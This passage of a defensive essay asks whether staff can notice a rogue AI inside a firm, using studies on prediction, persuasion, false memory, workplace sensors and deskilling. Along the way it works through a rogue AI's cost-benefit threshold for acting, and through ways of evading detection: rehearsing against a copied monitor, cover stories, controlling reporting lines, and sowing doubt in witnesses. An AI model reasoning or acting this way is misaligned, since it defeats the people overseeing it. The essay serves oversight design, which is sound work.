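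Park's simulations may have done better than Peng's because they used a newer model, or because a person's life story is more useful for predicting their views on politics and religion than their behavior in unfamiliar situations, including whether they would notice a rogue AI.

Guessing the electrician's character from her writing doesn't solve the problem either. Earlier studies cited in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between the personality traits that models inferred from text and those that people reported. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models mostly stayed close to the population average. According to research reviewed in *LEX-EC* (2026), models are poor at judging how confident to be in these guesses, so an AI might not detect when it had misjudged her.

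None of these studies directly tested whether a model can predict whether somebody would notice a hot cable or an odd invoice. Unlike the twins, an AI inside the firm might know from the rota that the electrician is off on Thursday, which would be more useful for predicting what she will notice than knowing her personality.

### Whether anyone will notice

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Peng's twins predicted individuals poorly but estimated average answers about as well as a survey of ten people would. Predicting opinions is not the same as predicting vigilance, but an AI could also read surveys of how firms discover fraud. It seems safest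 to assume that it can roughly estimate its chance of being caught.

Suppose it gains G if nobody notices its plan and loses L if somebody catches it, and call the chance of being caught p. On average the plan is worth (1 − p)G − pL, which is above zero when

p < G/(G + L)

If being caught is four times as bad for an AI as success is good, the threshold is 20%. An AI that cares only about the average outcome will act if it estimates that p, its chance of being caught, is below that, and hold back if p is above it.

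The threshold depends heavily on what the AI has to lose. If its developers are about to replace it, L might be only a quarter of G, and it would act at any p below 80%. If it could get something worth W by behaving well, the threshold would fall to (G − W)/(G + L), which is 10% if L is again four times G and W is half of G. An AI with good prospects is therefore easier to deter, though, as Karnofsky suggested, it may be waiting for a better moment.

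Only the AI's average estimate of p enters this calculation, so uncertainty about p doesn't by itself deter the AI. An AI that is sure p is 15% will act, and so will one that thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 30%. Making the AI risk-averse lowers the threshold, but its decision still depends only on the average. Uncertainty itself would deter only an AI that disliked unknown odds for their own sake.

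Uncertainty about what people will notice can make a long plan more attractive to an AI. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with the same chance of exposing it. If that chance is known to be 15%, the AI has a 20% chance of completing all ten steps undetected. If the chance is equally likely to be 0% for every step or 30% for every step, the AI's chance of success rises to 51%, because half the time no step can expose the plan.

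A large number of observers is a better deterrent. If 50 people each have a 2% chance of noticing the plan and trying to report it, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Twelve such people are enough to pass the 20% threshold. Predicting individuals would not help the AI much here. It could forecast that each of the 50 would do nothing, be right about each of them 98% of the time, and still face a 64% chance that somebody would try to report it.

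The 2% figure and the independence of the observers are both assumptions, and the second matters more. The table shows how the 64% changes when the observers share weaknesses.

| Arrangement of the 50 people | Chance that a warning gets through |
|---|---|
| Independent, and every warning gets through | 64% |
| Two separate reporting lines, each passing on a warning a quarter of the time | 28% |
| One reporting line that passes on a warning a quarter of the time | 16% |
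| Five teams whose members all notice or all miss the same things | 10% |
| A cover story that fools everyone nine times in ten | 10% |
| One reporting line that the AI controls | 0% |

In the cover story case, no one has any chance of noticing nine times in ten, and each person has a 20% chance the tenth time. That averages 2% per person, so a firm that tested its staff one at a time would see no difference from the top row. With the stakes assumed above, one unreliable manager or one good cover story is enough to make the plan worthwhile.

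Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of p, the chance that people catch it, rather than on the true value. Observers the AI doesn't know about may therefore catch it but can't deter it. A firm that wants both deterrence and detection should probably tell its AI systems that staff watch for trouble and report it, but not who does so or when.

### What unpredictability adds

Unpredictability also keeps an AI from rehearsing against a check it has never observed. Suppose an AI monitor catches 90% of the versions of a plan and always gives the same verdict on the same version. A rogue AI with a copy of the monitor can try 50 versions in private. If the verdicts are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of finding one that passes. The rogue AI gets only one attempt against a person who is as good as the monitor but whom it has never observed, and that attempt has a 10% chance of success.

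A rogue AI could rehearse against simulated people, but a poor simulation may give it false confidence. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the distortions in their digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. Park and colleagues found that even basing simulations on long interviews did not reduce this distortion in economic games. An AI that expected sensible behaviour might not have planned for Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who pursued a 75-cent discrepancy even though it was an inefficient use of his time. False confidence also makes the AI more likely to make an attempt, so a firm would be relying on catching it.

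The Ferrari executive made up his question about a book during the call, so nobody could have rehearsed an answer. Most people aren't that inventive under pressure, but a firm can get a similar benefit by choosing what to check at random. If an inspector visits a randomly chosen quarter of the server rooms each week and finds four-fifths of the problems in those rooms, she has a 20% chance of finding any given problem that week. An AI with all this information still couldn't avoid her, provided it couldn't see which rooms had been chosen.

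### Talking a witness out of it

An AI that fails to predict what a witness will notice may still be able to persuade her that she saw nothing important. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention this danger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warning that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions.

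AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

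Volume seems to explain much of the advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims mattered, whether or not they were true. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had.

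Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had shifted attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

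They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. These findings are reassuring about the scenario in which an AI gradually teaches a whole workforce to be less suspicious, but much less so about a witness who goes to the AI with a question. A technician who asks it why a room is so hot has started the conversation herself and wants to hear the answer. Many people already confide in chatbots, so she may tell the AI about her suspicion before she tells her manager.

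The AI only has to make her less sure of her suspicion, as AISI's agent briefly did with Demir, rather than convince her that all is well. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that AI could not increase that confidence when it tried. If suspicions behave like political beliefs, it is easier for a rogue AI to create doubt than for an honest assistant to encourage a correct hunch.

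The effects fade. In Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, and a rogue AI may only need the technician to keep quiet for a weekend.

A witness's memory may be at risk too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. A chatbot then asked some of them misleading questions, such as where the robbers had left their car, when the robbers had come on foot. If people went along with the mistake, the chatbot praised them and added detail. Afterwards, the chatbot group gave false answers to 36.4% of the misleading items, compared with 10.8% for people who had no interview. A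 week later, the chatbot group's figure was about the same, while the figure for those with no interview had risen to 20.4%. A witness should therefore write down what she saw, preferably on paper, before she discusses it with any AI.

All of these experiments tested persuasion on questions such as housing policy, which nobody can settle by physical inspection, and this limitation favours the defenders of human detection. The technician can go back and touch the rack, and if she does, she may be harder to persuade than a survey participant.

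Warning people about a chatbot sometimes makes it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions reduced its influence on all 60 issues tested, but a rogue AI would not reveal these. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a warning that is more useful to a firm. They told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which cut its influence by 28% and made them argue back more. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

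People may be easier for an AI to persuade when they don't argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, because they assumed it could not change its mind, and were persuaded more as a result. All the participants were talking to an AI, whatever they believed. Staff may therefore need to be told that an AI's explanation deserves at least as many objections as a colleague's.

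A second opinion can also undo the effect of an AI's lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models permitted to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that later corrections reversed the increase. For a witness to be corrected this way, somebody else must know that she had a suspicion, and telling a colleague before asking the AI would be enough.

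When there are many potential witnesses, persuading some of them not to report lowers the chance of an alarm less than one might expect. If the AI dissuaded half of all witnesses, each of the 50 people in the earlier example would have a 1% chance of raising the alarm instead of 2%, and the chance that at least one of them did so would fall from 64% to 39%. To get that below 20%, the AI would have to dissuade more than three-quarters of the witnesses, and it would first have to find out who they were. If they all report to one manager, the AI needs to persuade only that manager, and succeeding about 70% of the time would bring the chance of an alarm below 20%.

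## How sensors, data access and lost skill change the channel

In the experiments on predicting people, the AI had little data about each person, such as a two-hour interview or a few hundred survey answers. An AI inside a firm could have far more, because companies now record much of what their staff write, say and do. A rogue AI could use those records to find out what staff know. Staff may also know less if they hand work over to AI and stop learning what that work normally looks like.

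### Mail, meetings and keystrokes

Organizational context is the easiest of the four sources to record, because office work already leaves traces. An assistant connected to a company's mail, chat and files can see who really makes the decisions, and a meeting recorder transcribes remarks that people once made only aloud. The dates on a finance director's approvals, for example, can show that he approves everything on Fridays.

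Some companies have gone further and recorded their staff to train AI. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on the work computers of its American employees to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Meta told staff that its models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that Andrew Bosworth, the company's technology chief, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

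A keystroke log can capture details that no filing system would, such as a sentence a clerk typed and then deleted, or her long pause before approving an invoice. Software might detect her doubts from these details, much as CONCERN detects nurses' worry from their charting.

More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about passwords, immigration documents and being replaced. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, after it emerged that anyone at the company could read the data. The programme was still on hold in September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it came back. The company has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings. So codification can stall, at least where employees have some power to resist it.

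Records can also remain after the firm that made them closes. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes closing startups that sell their staff's old conversations. The buyers want to train AI agents, which need examples of how people divide up work and reach decisions. TechSpot reports that SimpleClosure, which winds down startups, has opened a platform for licensing such archives.

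An agent trained on these archives could learn how small companies tend to work, but it would need the records of the firm where it is running to find out who approves payments there. An assistant connected to those records therefore matters more for detection than any archive.

### Cameras, wearables and robots

Physical observation is harder to collect because somebody has to carry the sensor to the right place. To get sensors into homes, HUMXN (2026), a company that gathers data for training AI, announced in October that it would do free plumbing, electrical, heating and cleaning work for some homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. The technicians wear equipment that records video of the repairs, as Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports.

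HUMXN expects the recordings to show what a technician examines, what she tests, how she reacts when conditions change and how she decides a job is finished. She might not be able to explain several of these choices. Others are recording simpler skills. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they do housework.

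Video doesn't capture the smell of hot cable or the vibration an electrician feels through a panel. HUMXN chose cities with different climates and buildings to capture as much variety as possible, but recordings from many homes can't show what is normal in a particular server room. Somebody would have to leave a sensor in that room to find out.

A robot could be that sensor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. General-purpose language models are less reliable at such work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

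Neither result shows whether a robot would notice that something was wrong. But a packing robot carries cameras around the building all day, so its operator could learn what the place normally looks like. Robots would also weaken the argument that a rogue AI has to deal with people at some point. A rogue AI that controlled a robot could move a cable without sending a technician a work order, and if robots had replaced most of the technicians, fewer people would be there to see the cable move.

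### What people tell chatbots

Personal relationships leave fewer records at work, but people write about them to chatbots. Someone who asks for help with an awkward email to her manager will often explain what he is like, what he said last time and what he is likely to resent. That description isn't in any company database, and the manager doesn't know it exists.

The number of people who might do this is still growing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, though that figure doesn't show how much any of them confide. The provider keeps most of these conversations, so the manager's employer can't read them, but another company can acquire them. Character.AI, a bankrupt AI companion company, announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that adult users' data would move with it, subject to court approval.

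Friends and colleagues still know things about each other that they have never told a machine, probably including the book recommendation that exposed the fake Ferrari chief executive.

### People whom AI agents can hire

An AI can now pay someone to go and check whether there is an unfamiliar van at the loading dock. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises a marketplace, open since February 2026, where AI agents can hire people through software. The marketplace has more than 787,000 worker profiles and suggests sending someone to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event".

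AI agents have made little use of it so far. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks listed at the end of May. Labels on the site attributed 676 to humans, 72 to agents or bots, and 31 to "other". The 72 agent or bot tasks came from only 20 account names. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that humans who run or use agents post most listings.

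However, the labels may undercount agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked at 303 listings in February and found that 99 had arrived through software connections, although the site labelled all 99 posters as human. People can use software connections too, so 99 is not a count of AI employers, but workers on the site had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent had hired them.

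About half of YeckehZaare's tasks required someone to act in the physical world, and 37% required photographs as proof. In 31%, workers had to prove their identity, although nobody could verify who was employing them. An AI employer might therefore know exactly who a worker was if she later became suspicious of it.

Pérez Colomé describes a task that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did it, though the listing never explained its purpose. It may have been an art project, like another task in which a Hungarian artist paid $70 for a person to hold up a sign in Budapest, but it still suggests that a rogue AI could get odd errands done without giving a reason. Many people apply for such work; the 303 listings in the February study had attracted about 51,000 applications.

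Hired people can't fully replace local witnesses. A stranger sent to a loading dock can report that a white van is there, but not that the usual van is blue. To learn what is normal, the AI would have to send people repeatedly, and each visit would give the dock workers another chance to notice someone photographing their vans and wonder why.

### Which AI can read the recordings

The fact that some AI can now read a source of information doesn't mean that a rogue AI can. A coding agent at a bank may have no access to the bank's cameras. What a clerk tells a chatbot in confidence may be stored on the chatbot provider's servers, while the AI that processes her firm's invoices comes from a different company. If a camera saves its pictures only to a disk in a locked cupboard, an AI can't see them unless it gets someone to open the cupboard.

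These barriers depend on people maintaining them. Meta's recordings turned out to be open to the whole company, and they reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Any AI agent with an ordinary employee's access could presumably have read them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that a capable system can get past even working permissions.

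But monitors can detect a break-in, so an AI that has to steal the door records risks being caught before its real plan has begun. An AI that already has the records can study a technician's habits without doing anything unusual. Buying the cameras, mail system and door locks from separate providers means the AI needs more break-ins, unless one administrator's password opens all three.

Defenders can use the same sensors, so a firm has to decide whether a new one helps it more than it helps a rogue AI. Suppose the AI monitors have missed a threat and a technician has the 30% chance of catching it assumed earlier. A camera with its own monitor would catch 40% of what she misses. If the rogue AI cannot see the camera's feed, the chance that both miss falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If it can see the feed, assume the worst, which is that it learns her routine, avoids the camera as well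 and always escapes. Writing a for the chance that the rogue AI can see the feed, the camera is worth installing if

a + 0.42(1 − a) < 0.7

which holds when a is below about 48%. A poorer camera that caught only 10% of what she missed would need a to be below 19%.

On these assumptions, a decent camera doesn't need perfect security to be worthwhile. But recordings that nobody uses for detection, such as keystroke logs kept only to train a model, don't help catch a rogue AI, so any chance that one can read them leaves the firm worse off as far as detection goes.

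### Doctors with the AI switched off

Even if nobody recorded anything, people could still lose what they know through lack of practice. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from roughly the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

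The share of these unaided examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the AI.

| Examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations without AI | 28.4% | 22.4% |
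| Without AI, by the 14 male doctors | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| Without AI, by the 5 female doctors | 37.5% | 22.4% |
| Examinations with AI | none done | 25.3% |

Most of the overall drop came from five doctors, all women. If they had kept finding adenomas at their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about two percentage points instead of six. They had started well above everyone else, so part of their decline may mean only that an unusually good few months had ended. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility about the centres that had the best results beforehand.

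The bottom row of the table is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced, though chance could explain the difference. The doctors may have become worse at finding them, with the AI only partly making up for it, or the patients may have changed.

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this can miss other differences. The centres found advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, at almost the same rate per examination in both periods.

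If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors were more likely looking less carefully than losing their skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose it. That would be better news for a firm worried about rogue AI, because an expert whose attention has drifted should recover faster than one who has lost the skill.

### Engineers who never learned

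People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked developers to use a programming library they didn't know and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The developers with the assistant finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

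The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is close to what overseers of AI need to do. But the trial had only 52 participants and used a task of about 25 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what happens over a career.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

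The companies building the most capable AI now have it write much of their code. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

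These figures suggest that few people can have read most of the code closely, let alone have a feel for how it should behave. Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he knew roughly how long a login should take. An engineer whose system changes every week has much less time to learn such things, and they may be out of date by the time she has learned them. The figures don't show that the engineers have become less skilled.

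### What happens to the time saved

Defenders of human detection can reply that AI gives people more time for inspections. For example, the inspector who visits a random quarter of the server rooms each week and finds four-fifths of the problems there has a 20% chance of finding any one problem. If AI takes over her paperwork and she visits half the rooms, her chance doubles to 40%. If she also becomes a fifth worse at spotting problems, roughly the drop in the Polish study, her chance is still 32%.

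Her employer decides whether she can spend the time this way. When the end of screening freed capacity at the Polish centres, they used it to see more patients, with good reason, since people were waiting. A firm with a backlog of orders would probably also use the freed time to get more work done. It might also decide that it needed only one inspector instead of two.

The time would also have to go to work that exposes people to the details. A clerk who switches from processing invoices to approving an AI's summaries of them has more time per invoice but sees less of each one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes this argument about lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts for years without writing any.

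### Keeping the channel open

The easiest precaution is to confirm unusual requests through a different channel from the one they came through. This is how the Arup employee discovered the fraud, although only after sending the money, and how FireEye settled whose phone was trying to register. The clerk who gets an odd payment request should ring her manager on a number she already has or walk over to his desk. Speaking to him in person also rules out a cloned voice. Twenty such calls a week, at five minutes each, would take her 100 minutes.

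In-person inspection works best on problems that last. If an inspector has an independent 20% chance each week of finding a problem, she has a 95% chance of finding it within 13 weeks. If she overlooks the same fifth of problems on every visit, that chance falls to 78%. Neither figure applies to a plan that leaves no trace in the rooms she visits.

The World Economic Forum essay notes that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and it recommends that employers require similar practice from people who supervise AI. For example, a clerk could process a batch of invoices by hand one day a month, which would take about 5% of her working time. The coding trial's results by type of AI use hint at a milder option, in which junior staff can ask AI for explanations but must write some of the code themselves. Nobody has yet shown that either practice makes people better at noticing a misbehaving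 AI.

Reporting lines that no AI handles are hard to maintain. If a firm logs keystrokes, it records a technician's report before she sends it, and if it transcribes calls, it also has a copy of what she says on the phone. To avoid being recorded, she needs to speak to someone in person, in a room without a meeting recorder. That person may have only a paper notebook for working out which reports are related. A notebook is slow to search, but a rogue AI can't secretly delete its pages.

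Evaluators who work inside AI companies could add a second route for warnings. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

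An outsider who spends months in an office can learn which rules people ignore and hear what worries them. At OpenAI that spring, one team had seen agents passing messages weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what was happening. An evaluator who heard about it over lunch could have told someone outside the company. METR's staff might also recognise the same odd behaviour at two companies, if their agreements allow them to share what they saw at each.

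The arrangements are too new to have much of a track record. Six people can't overhear much in a large company, and the agreed scope may leave out the team that has seen something strange. Their access would add more independent detection if some of them talked to staff and visited the machines instead of reading logs that the company's monitors already check.

Recording employees too much would undermine several of these measures. Meta's staff objected to the loss of privacy, and people who believe their employer reads everything may also stop sharing their doubts with colleagues. Suspicions often become reports through those conversations. A firm can avoid some of this by using sensors to monitor equipment rather than people. A thermometer in the server room is enough to show that idle machines are running hot, and it doesn't help a rogue AI learn who spends time near them.
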